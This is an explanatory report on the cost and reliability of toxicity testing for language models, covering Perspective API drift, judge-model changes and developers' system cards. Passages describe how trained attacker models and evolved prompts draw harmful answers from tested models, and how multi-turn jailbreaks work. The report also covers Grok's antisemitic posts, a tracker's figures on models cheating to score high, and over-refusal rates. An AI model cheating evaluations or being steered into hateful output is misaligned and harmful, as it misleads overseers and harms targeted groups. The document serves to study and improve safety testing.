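But rounding the parameters slightly changes the probability of every token, and toxicity tests are sensitive to small changes in rare events. Suppose compression raises the share of a model's outputs that are toxic from 2% to 2.5%. Most users wouldn't notice, but with 25 outputs per prompt, the toxicity probability rises from about 40% to about 47%, if all prompts are equally risky. Compression could just as well lower the rate, or weaken the model's refusals without changing its other behaviour. To find out which has happened, the tester has to run some of the same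 prompts on the uncompressed model. A published score should therefore state the precision of the model tested.

### Why searches and trained attackers cost more

Fixed prompts are cheap because somebody else has already written them. In an adaptive search such as EvoTox, the tester also pays for a second model to write each new prompt. Suppose this second model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, reads 500 tokens of instructions and examples, and writes a 50-token prompt. Each prompt then costs $0.0030, almost as much as the $0.0032 for a 150-token answer without reasoning.

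A search also makes poor use of discounts. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that customers submit in batches and do not need answered immediately. A tester with a fixed list can submit all 25,000 requests together, but a search with ten rounds needs at least ten batches, one after another, because each round builds on the last.

The largest extra cost of evolving prompts comes when there is another model to test. Shelar and Desell found that prompts evolved on one model work less well on most others, so a thorough tester would have to repeat the search for every release, while a fixed list of prompts can be reused at no cost.

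Even so, a single search is affordable. Each pairing in the EvoTox experiments needed 5,000 variants. At the prices above, writing and answering them would cost about $31 without reasoning, compared with $16 for 5,000 answers to fixed prompts.

Training an attacker is much more demanding. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, trained a version of Mistral 7B to attack other models. The attacker receives a harmful answer and writes a question, together with the opening words of a reply, that should lead the tested model to give that answer. Its reward during training is

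r = log P(harmful answer | question, opening words)

P is the probability that the tested model assigns to the harmful answer, so a higher reward means the attack has made that answer more likely. The tested model has to calculate this probability for every training example, so it must stay in memory throughout training and its token probabilities must be accessible.

Training also takes far more memory than running a model. Besides the parameters, the program stores a gradient for each one and several running values that guide the next update. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter attacker. Atoxia also keeps an unchanged copy of the attacker for comparison, which adds 14 GB. The model being tested adds another 14 GB if it is the same size.

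Du and colleagues used four Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs to test models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They write that they lacked the computing resources to scale the method to larger models and could not guarantee the same performance on newer ones. They attacked closed models such as GPT-4o by reusing attackers trained on small open models.

The training may not always have been worth the computing power it required. Du and colleagues also tested the attacker without training and measured the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Training raised this share from 87.5% to 98.1% against Mistral 7B, but left it almost unchanged against Llama 3 8B, at 69.2% before and 68.3% after. A group without four such cards could have found most of the same weaknesses in these two models with the untrained attacker.

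### Rising benchmark costs and unreported budgets

Gundlach and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that testing is becoming more expensive. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, competition mathematics and software repair.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year, while the price of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of between three and eighteen. Both can be true because the best models use many more tokens. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the bill is ten times higher. Averaged over all models, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, and for some models a single run of the software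 benchmark cost thousands of dollars. They warn that these costs strain small academic groups and favour companies such as Artificial Analysis, which have more capital but publish only some of their data.

The range of three to eighteen is wide because the analysis of the best models had only five to seven record-setting results per benchmark. The trend also applies only partly to toxicity, because a better score in mathematics may require a longer solution, but insults don't get longer as models improve. A toxicity test costs more with new models mainly if their price per token is higher or they reason before every answer. Flagship prices per token fell in late 2026, so reasoning is the main concern, especially in models like Fable 5.2 that always reason.

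Some other evaluations now run on a much larger scale. McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task on five of their benchmarks. At Opus 5.5's input price, 30 million tokens would cost $120 without caching, so one attempt at one task could cost more than generating 25,000 short answers.

The larger budgets raised scores much more on some tests than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, an even larger budget increase added only 0.3 points. A score from a small budget may therefore understate what a model can do, and nobody can tell by how much without trying a larger budget.

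Readers often cannot find out what the budget was. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 56% did not say how many independent attempts the model had at each task, and 93% mentioned no limit on cost. None of the benchmarks measures toxicity, so toxicity papers may report these details more or less often.

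The number of attempts matters in red teaming. With an attacker trained on Llama 2, Du and colleagues got a harmful answer from GPT-4o for 25% of requests when they made one attempt and for 61.5% when they made ten. Without knowing the number of attempts, a reader could not tell from either figure whether GPT-4o was safer than another model or had only been attacked fewer times.

### The price of an audit

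An outside audit costs far more than any test described so far. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance and offer price estimates that they call highly uncertain. The lowest level would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. Auditors would test several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and would also review documents and interview key staff. The next level, with deeper access and at least several months of work, might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels would require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, but neither is technically feasible yet.

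Brundage and colleagues do not divide these sums into staff and computing. But $300,000 would pay for 3,750 runs of the $80 test, so tokens for short answers can hardly be the main expense. Most of the money presumably goes to specialists. Researchers whose toxicity study needs only a model's public answers avoid nearly all of this expense, but they cannot check a developer's internal records or learn how the model behaves without its filters.

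### Is compute the bottleneck?

Some researchers cite computing power as a limit. Gehman and colleagues chose the smallest GPT-2 because of their budget, and Du and colleagues could not move beyond small models. These examples do not establish that cost is why outside groups fall behind new releases.

Recent studies suggest that simple tests cost little. Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories influence models that have to apply fixed rules, for example to loan applications. Their main experiment made 16,564 calls, used 9.4 million tokens and cost $5.35, or about three hundredths of a cent per call. Further experiments cost about $45. Most of the models were small and cheap, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of testing flagship models, but a toxicity test with short prompts and answers would use fewer tokens per call.

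*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gives a better idea of the cost of stronger models. It measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist, and collected 199,840 answers, about as many as eight toxicity tests of 25,000 answers each would collect. The estimated cost was $1,160.29, including an abandoned run. Just under 40,000 answers cost $11 from DeepSeek V3.2 and $427 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many research grants could cover even the larger amount. Earlier versions of the paper gave the total as $860.90, but the stored records of the calls do not reproduce the earlier figures for Anthropic's and Google's models.

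Cost also doesn't explain why toxicity papers test old models. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which needs 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Limited hardware is a good reason to choose a small model, but one of the same size released last month would need the same 16 GB. *PersonaHate* included Claude 3 Haiku, which was already old. Sending the paper's 3,400 requests to a model priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens would cost only about $11 with short answers, or about $147 with 2,000 reasoning tokens per request.

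Labour is harder to price and may matter more. Someone has to set up the model, check that the scorer works on its answers, read a sample of them and write up the results. Human ratings like those in the EvoTox study also take specialists' time. The formula leaves out all of this work, most of which has to be repeated for every model.

A small group can afford to run a fixed test of one or two thousand prompts on almost any model with a public API, provided that reasoning is off or brief. It can also afford a search like EvoTox on a few models, or the full 2020 set on a cheap model. It probably cannot afford to run the full set on flagships that reason at length, since one such test can cost more than $100,000. That test would also take weeks under ordinary rate limits. White-box work on the largest open-weight models and training attackers against them also require a cluster of data-centre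 cards, because cheap hosting does not give access to the gradients.

Between these extremes, the cost depends on how many combinations of model and configuration a group wants to test. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, testing ten models in four configurations each, with 25,000 answers per combination, would cost $3,200 without reasoning and $43,200 with 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer. The group would have to pay about the same again to test the next ten models.

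## Can toxicity scores taken at different times be compared?

A group that cannot afford to retest ten old models can instead add each new model's score to an existing table. The comparison is fair only if the scoring tool still scores a given text as it did when the group tested the old models.

Readers make the same assumption when they compare papers. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. These figures don't establish that base models have become less than half as toxic, because the two studies used different prompts and Jigsaw changed Perspective API, the scoring tool they both used, in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues chose the tool partly because it scores large datasets consistently, but even if it does so within a single run, it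 hasn't done so over the six years between the studies.

### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, building on joint work with Wikimedia. Most researchers use only the toxicity score, one of the six it provides. The service was free, covered 18 languages and returned scores in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw also published more about it than most companies publish about their commercial services, and its link to Google gave it credibility. After RealToxicityPrompts and other well-known benchmarks adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable figures had a reason to use it.

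*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared Perspective with other detectors of abusive text, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussions, and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. The remaining 18 were critiques of the tool. In the 140 papers that used Perspective for evaluation, measurement or filtering, any error in the scores could pass straight into the findings or the training data.

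### Old text, new scores

Jigsaw retrained the tool repeatedly, warned that scores might change without notice, and gave users no way to choose an older version. It had good reasons to update the tool. New slurs keep appearing, and according to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth was much fairer. But even when an update makes the tool more accurate, the new scores can't be compared with older ones.

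Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the size of this effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The published scores date from 2020, and the text had not changed, so any difference came from the tool. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. The number of sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

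Some of the old scores were wrong. The score for the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words joined to other words, which the older version had missed. Judging by these extreme cases, the newer version was better.

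Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM takes five continuations for each prompt, and its main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that count as toxic. The benchmark was only about six months old, but rescoring changed the toxic share of 13 models and the rank of 24. In the ranking, where first place is the least toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept its share of 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' shares had fallen below it.

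Most of these changes were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top. A reader looking for one of the safest models would have made much the same choice from either table, but could have been misled when comparing two models in the lower half.

Papers on reducing toxicity have the same problem when they copy older scores. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, took its comparison figures from an earlier paper. Within months of its acceptance, rescoring lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. But when Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods with the same version of the scoring tool, UDDIA compared less favourably with the others than in the published figures.

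Testers can also mix versions within a single test. Many keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and score only the new continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues showed that this made the five original models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and continuations did. The difference was largest for toxic prompts, presumably because the old toxic group includes thousands of harmless sentences, which tend to have harmless continuations.

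### How an update can favor the newer model

Suppose a group tests an invented model, Alder, in 2024 and another, Birch, in 2026. Between the two tests, the developer of the scoring tool releases an unannounced update that lowers many scores. The table shows the share of outputs that each version of the tool would rate as toxic.

| Model | Old version of the tool | New version of the tool |
|---|---|---|
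| Alder | 10% (published in 2024) | 6% |
| Birch | 12% | 7% (published in 2026) |

Both versions of the tool find more toxic output from Birch than from Alder. But the group publishes 10% for Alder and 7% for Birch, which makes Birch look safer, because the two figures come from different versions. Each figure is correct for the version that produced it, and readers could not detect the problem from the published table.

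An update that raised scores would make newer models look worse. The changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found mostly lowered scores, so comparisons across those years probably make newer models look less toxic relative to older ones than they are.

If the group has kept Alder's outputs, it can correct the comparison by scoring them again. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their models' outputs along with the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the organisers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the organisers should rescore every model. If they cannot rescore a model, they should remove it or mark it as outdated.

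### Faults that matter more for newer models

Perspective's scores for new models would have been doubtful even if Jigsaw had never updated it. It scores a text without the conversation around it, which matters more for chatbots than for models that continue web pages. If a user asks whether immigrants deserve to be treated as human beings and the model replies "No, of course not", the answer is hateful, but Perspective scores only those four words, which are harmless on their own. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it also makes the opposite mistake, flagging counterspeech (text that argues against hatred) as hateful. A model that explains why a slur is offensive could therefore score as more toxic than one that refuses to discuss it.

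Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation does not mention. The 20-token continuations of 2020 fit easily within this limit, but a 150-token answer in English is usually about 600 characters long, so an insult in its last sentence might not affect the score.

The tool is also weak at detecting implicit hate, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. If safety training stops a model from using slurs but not from politely expressing contempt for a group, its score will improve more than its behaviour.

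Then there is the meaning of the score itself. Jigsaw intended it to be read as a probability, but according to Hartmann and colleagues it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score s were an exact probability for that dataset, the probability for other text would depend on π, the share of that text that is toxic:

odds of being toxic = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

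If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, an output scoring 0.5 has odds of 1 × 0.05 / 0.95 of being toxic, which is a probability of 5%, and one scoring 0.8 has a probability of about 17%. Real scores will not follow the formula exactly, but as models become less toxic, a larger share of the outputs above any threshold will be false alarms.

Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. Using it again to score the finished model makes the test partly circular. Suppose Perspective catches 70 of every 100 hateful passages in the training data. The model still learns from the 30 it misses, and when the model writes similar passages, Perspective gives them low scores too. The filter also removes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, including a disproportionate amount of African-American English and writing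 by or about LGBTQ+ people. The model may therefore handle such language badly, and a toxicity score would not show this.

In the tool's defense, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's openness made the faults unusually easy to find, and that the tool still outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic tests.

### What ends on 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and says users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026. It says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

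After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score new outputs or to check a published score by running the text again. Every benchmark that depends on it will be impossible to repeat unless Jigsaw releases the underlying models. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release them, along with the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive gives all six scores for each text and when it was scored, but not the texts themselves, which users must get from the original datasets. It covers RealToxicityPrompts and nearly two million news comments. Anyone who develops a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

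The archive cannot provide a score for a model released next year, because it does not contain that model's outputs. It also records Perspective only as it was in mid-2026. Perspective does not report its version number, so if Jigsaw changed it during those three months, the dates would be the only clue.

### Choosing a replacement

Researchers can score text for toxicity with a classifier they download, a moderation service run by another company, or a judge model. Hartmann and colleagues compare the first two and some specialised judge models, and find none that offers both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

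| Tool | Can users keep the same version? | What decides what counts as toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, if they keep the downloaded files | Training data published by Jigsaw |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No, the model behind the name may change | Thirteen categories set by OpenAI |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma (open-weight judges) | Yes, if they also keep the prompt | A written policy in the prompt |
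| Closed judge models | Only while the developer offers that snapshot | A written policy in the prompt |

Detoxify is the simplest choice for repeatable scores. It was trained on data from Jigsaw, so its definition of toxicity is close to Perspective's. This helps continuity, but Detoxify shares some of Perspective's faults. According to its documentation, it tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers only seven languages.

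Judge models can read the whole conversation and follow a detailed policy, but they have biases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven language models on news comments that human raters had already labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

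Haiku had the same bias on Reddit and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. The bias may therefore have little effect on tests of chat answers but distort tests in which a model continues text from a web forum. The usual check, which compares scores with human labels, would not reveal it. On one sample, a version of the Haiku test agreed with the human labels better than Google's Gemma did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's scores wrongly showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, because deeper replies use "you" more often, while Gemma's scores and the human ratings showed it falling.

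Missing verdicts can also bias a test, because a tester who ignores them may lose some of the worst text. Yue and Vance left out threads in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to give a usable answer for at least one comment. In those threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest of the sample.

### When the judge model changes

A group that uses a closed judge model will have to replace it when the developer retires it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what such a change does, using proposals for machine-learning research instead of toxic text. They gave the same proposals to old and new versions of several judges and found three kinds of change:

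- **The whole scale moved.** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers can largely correct the average by recalibrating the scores.
- **The order changed.** Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. No single conversion can correct this, so researchers have to rescore the old items with the new judge.
- **The scores stopped distinguishing between items.** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, relevant justification for each one. Researchers shouldn't use a judge in this state.

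These problems overlap in practice, and even the Qwen update changed the order of many proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 trial calls on items of known quality to find out which problem a new judge has. Their trial correctly showed that recalibration could help after the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On a larger set, the two versions put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. Nobody has shown that the same thresholds work for toxicity. The Mistral judge that failed on proposals still worked on code reviews, so a group measuring toxicity would need to run the trial on the kind of model outputs it plans to score.

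A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model. Asking the same judge several times hardly helped either, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. On one dataset, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

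Freezing an open-weight judge avoids these changes, but the models it grades keep changing. In experiments on mathematical answers, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on the answers of weaker models lost accuracy on those of stronger ones. A frozen toxicity judge could likewise miss new slurs or styles of abuse, so its scores would become less accurate even though they remained repeatable.

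### Connecting old scores to new ones

A bridging study scores the same outputs with the old tool and the new one, so that any difference comes from the tools. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had to do this when they noticed that Perspective had begun to return much lower scores for many comments in May 2022. They were estimating how common toxic comments on news stories were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and crowd workers had already labelled 3,460 comments for them. With these labels, they estimated what a score s meant under each version:

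P(people call the comment toxic | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The values of a and b differ between the versions, so the same score can correspond to different probabilities. Toxicity appeared to drop sharply in May 2022 when Wu and Resnick used the raw scores, but changed only slightly when they used the converted probabilities. The smaller change is more believable because people on three platforms are unlikely to have become politer just when the tool changed.

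The conversion assumes that a score means the same thing in new text as in the labelled comments. Another standard method, which makes a different assumption, still showed a sharp drop. By the end of 2022, though, the two methods gave different answers about whether Twitter or Reddit was more toxic. A score also meant different things on different platforms, so a conversion based on news comments may not work for chatbot answers.

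Converting between Perspective scores and those of its replacement therefore requires outputs from language models. Researchers would score saved outputs from several old and new models with both tools and ask people to label a sample. They would then work out a conversion using some of the models and test it on the others. A group that already has access to Perspective has to collect its scores before the service closes.

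Here is an invented result for 10,000 outputs:

| | New tool: toxic | New tool: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: toxic | 500 | 500 |
| Perspective: not toxic | 200 | 8,800 |

Perspective flags 10% of the outputs as toxic and the new tool flags 7%, so multiplying the old rate by 0.7 gives the right total for this collection. This may not work for individual models, because the tools disagree about 700 outputs. If the 200 that only the new tool flags are politely worded contempt, a model that writes mostly in this style would have a higher rate with the new tool, and multiplying its old rate by 0.7 would increase the error.

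Expected maximum toxicity is even harder to convert, because the output with the highest Perspective score for a prompt may not have the highest score from the new tool. Researchers need every output to recalculate it, but many papers published only the final figures, and researchers can't generate new outputs from a retired closed model.

A bridge built in late 2026 covers only the last version of Perspective. It cannot convert scores from 2020 unless somebody kept the outputs or has scores from both versions for comparable text. It also cannot correct mistakes that both tools make. If neither tool recognises polite contempt for a group, their scores will agree closely on such text, and only the human labels will show that both are wrong.

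## Do developers' own tests fill the gap?

Developers can start testing much earlier than outsiders, who have to wait for access, pay for every answer and find a new scoring tool. TecAdmin lists eight closed models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November 2026, far more than most outside groups could test in that time. Developers often publish their own results in a system card (sometimes called a model card), a report on a model's testing and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the same day as the model, so the evaluation lag was zero. Until outside studies appear, a card may be the only published evidence of how a closed model handles hate and harassment.

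But the tests in these cards don't measure toxicity as Perspective defines it. Companies mainly count answers that break their own content policies, and they often choose requests likely to provoke such answers. A model could do well on these tests and still give rude answers to ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe.

### What four companies report

OpenAI's most informative figures on hate come from its Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these represent difficult conversations from real use, including cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The conversations run over several turns, and a language model grades the answers (*GPT-5* system card). The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policies, so 1 is perfect. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse the web and act for its user, OpenAI published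 results on these benchmarks in *ChatGPT agent* and on an easier standard set in *User confirmations*, a page of the same system card.

Newer models do not always score better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card gives hate scores of 0.923 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.852 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.904 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.827 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Between the last two, the failure rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Whether chance could explain the rise depends on how many conversations were tested. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about one time in nine if each were tested on 100 conversations, but almost never if each were tested on 1,000.

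OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. Astra scored lower for hate on harmful requests that combined text and images, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Geekweek reports in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* that the version of GPT-6.2 used in ChatGPT did better than GPT-6 Sol on this kind of test, apart from a small drop for extremism.

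Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model responds safely. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 across a wide range of topics. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of that model's card. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rates as high and its performance on these tests as comparable to Opus 4.8's.

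Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as a rise or fall in percentage points relative to another model. A two-point fall could be from 99% to 97% or from 62% to 60%, so readers can't tell from the change alone how often the model fails.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for models that can use software tools. The tasks include harassment, but also fraud and cybercrime, so the figure is not a toxicity score.

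| Model | Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025) | Standard set | Hate categories combined: 1.000 | Easier prompts |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025) | Production Benchmarks | Threatening harassment: 0.803; threatening hate: 0.891; non-violent hate: 0.926 | Harder prompts |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI, 2026) | Production Benchmarks | Hate: 0.827; extremism: 0.943 | Harder prompts, system-level safeguards off |
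| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025) | Single harmful requests | All topics: 98.76% harmless | English only, with and without extended reasoning |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Single harmful requests | All topics: 97.84% harmless | Some test categories changed since earlier cards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026) | Automated safety tests | Change relative to another model | Excludes human evaluation and red teaming |
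| Grok 4.20 (xAI, 2026) | AgentHarm | All tasks: 0.30 violations | Tasks that involve software tools |

### Why nobody can rank the companies

The two rows for ChatGPT agent show how much scores depend on the prompts. It had a perfect score for hate on the standard set, which included threatening harassment, but on the harder set it failed almost one in five conversations about threatening harassment. A company that published only the first result would seem to have solved the problem. Developers have a good reason to keep their prompts private, since a published test can end up in training data, but outsiders then cannot judge how hard the test was.

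Each company also grades answers against its own policy. OpenAI's combined score for hate covers threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate and extremist propaganda. That list has no separate category for insults without a threat, so a model that called its user an idiot might still pass. Another company might count the insult as harassment. Two companies with the same policy could still get different results from the same answers if they used different judge models.

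OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure how the model itself behaves. A company that left its filters on would probably get a better score, even if its model were no safer.

Anthropic's overall rate can also hide a weakness in one area. Suppose the test has 15 topics of equal size. A model could respond safely to only 90% of the hateful requests and still reach 98.76% overall if it averaged 99.4% on the other 14 topics.

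Even cards from a single company are hard to compare. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not generally compare scores from different cards. The *GPT-5.6* card adds that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those published earlier. Cards can also change after publication. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a medical benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong settings. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

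### What a 99% pass rate leaves open

Once nearly every answer passes, a test can measure little further progress. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. Anthropic included harder, experimental tests in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, much as OpenAI had introduced its Production Benchmarks when the standard set became too easy.

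When scores are close to 100%, the failure rate is more informative than the pass rate. Claude Mythos Preview's failure rate was 2.16%, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%, although its score was only 1.4 percentage points lower. Some of this difference could come from the changes to the test categories.

The margins of error in the Claude 4.1 card also give an idea of the size of the test. Anthropic reports 98.76% with a margin of 0.29 points. If this is the usual 95% margin and the answers are independent, the number of answers, n, follows from

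n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9876 × 0.0124 / 0.0029² ≈ 5,600

About 70 of those answers would have failed, across all topics. If one-fifteenth of the test covered hate and those answers failed at the average rate, about five of 370 would have failed. With so few failures, the true rate for hate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%, even though the overall figure is fairly precise.

How many harmful answers a pass rate allows depends on how many harmful requests the model receives:

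expected harmful answers = harmful requests × (1 − pass rate)

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion users, according to Geekweek. If one user in a thousand made one hateful request a week, ChatGPT would receive 1.2 million such requests a week. A model that handled 99% of them safely would give 12,000 hateful answers a week, before any filter blocked them. At 99.9%, it would give 1,200. OpenAI's failure rate of 17.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant can't be used in this calculation, because the company chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

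A determined user can also keep trying, and a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. But the graders look for answers that could meaningfully help with a harmful request, so a racist insult might not count as a failure. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. A high score for resisting jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't produce hate speech.

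A model can also pass these tests by refusing too much. According to the LessWrong commentary, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are low, but they don't show how often either model refuses a particular kind of request, such as a moderator asking what a slur means.

### When the instructions change

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI held several instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid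 of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of a post in the reply.

If xAI's account is right, the system changed but the underlying model did not. An accurate toxicity score for Grok from the week before would not have predicted what happened. Companies normally publish a system card with a new model, but they can change a chatbot's instructions at any time without publishing new test results.

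xAI's explanation may be incomplete, however. Instructions to be blunt and to match another person's tone do not mention Hitler or Jews, and a model with stronger safety training might have followed them without praising Hitler. The model's training therefore probably contributed. Running the same snapshot with the old instructions and the new ones, on the same posts, would show how much the instructions changed its output. Repeating the test with another model would show whether Grok was unusually easy to influence.

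A developer could run such a comparison before every change to the instructions. It needs only a fixed set of prompts, and a company of this size can easily afford to generate a few thousand short answers. The prompts would have to include hostile posts like those users write on X, because a standard set of harmless questions might have missed the problem.

### Outside tests of the same models

A shared benchmark avoids many of the problems with comparing system cards, because one organisation gives every model the same prompts and grades all the answers by the same rules. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark does this with 12,000 prompts that developers do not see in advance. Most of its grades depend on how a model's share of unacceptable answers compares with a reference system's, but the top grade, "Excellent", requires a share below 0.1%. The first results, published in December 2024, covered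 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The grades allow a fair comparison between these four models, but they are not evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Some outside testers cover newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a tracker run by the security start-up Gray Swan. Its results include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7, which were at most a few weeks old. The tracker has 17 indicators, and those that UA.News describes include political bias and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other text, but not toxicity. The tracker allows comparisons between companies that separate system cards could not support. For example, the rate at which models cheat to get a high score was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

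Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over them. But it also works with companies it assesses. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test Astra's robustness, and Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker, developed 12 new tests with Gray Swan. Readers should know about these relationships, though they don't make the results wrong.

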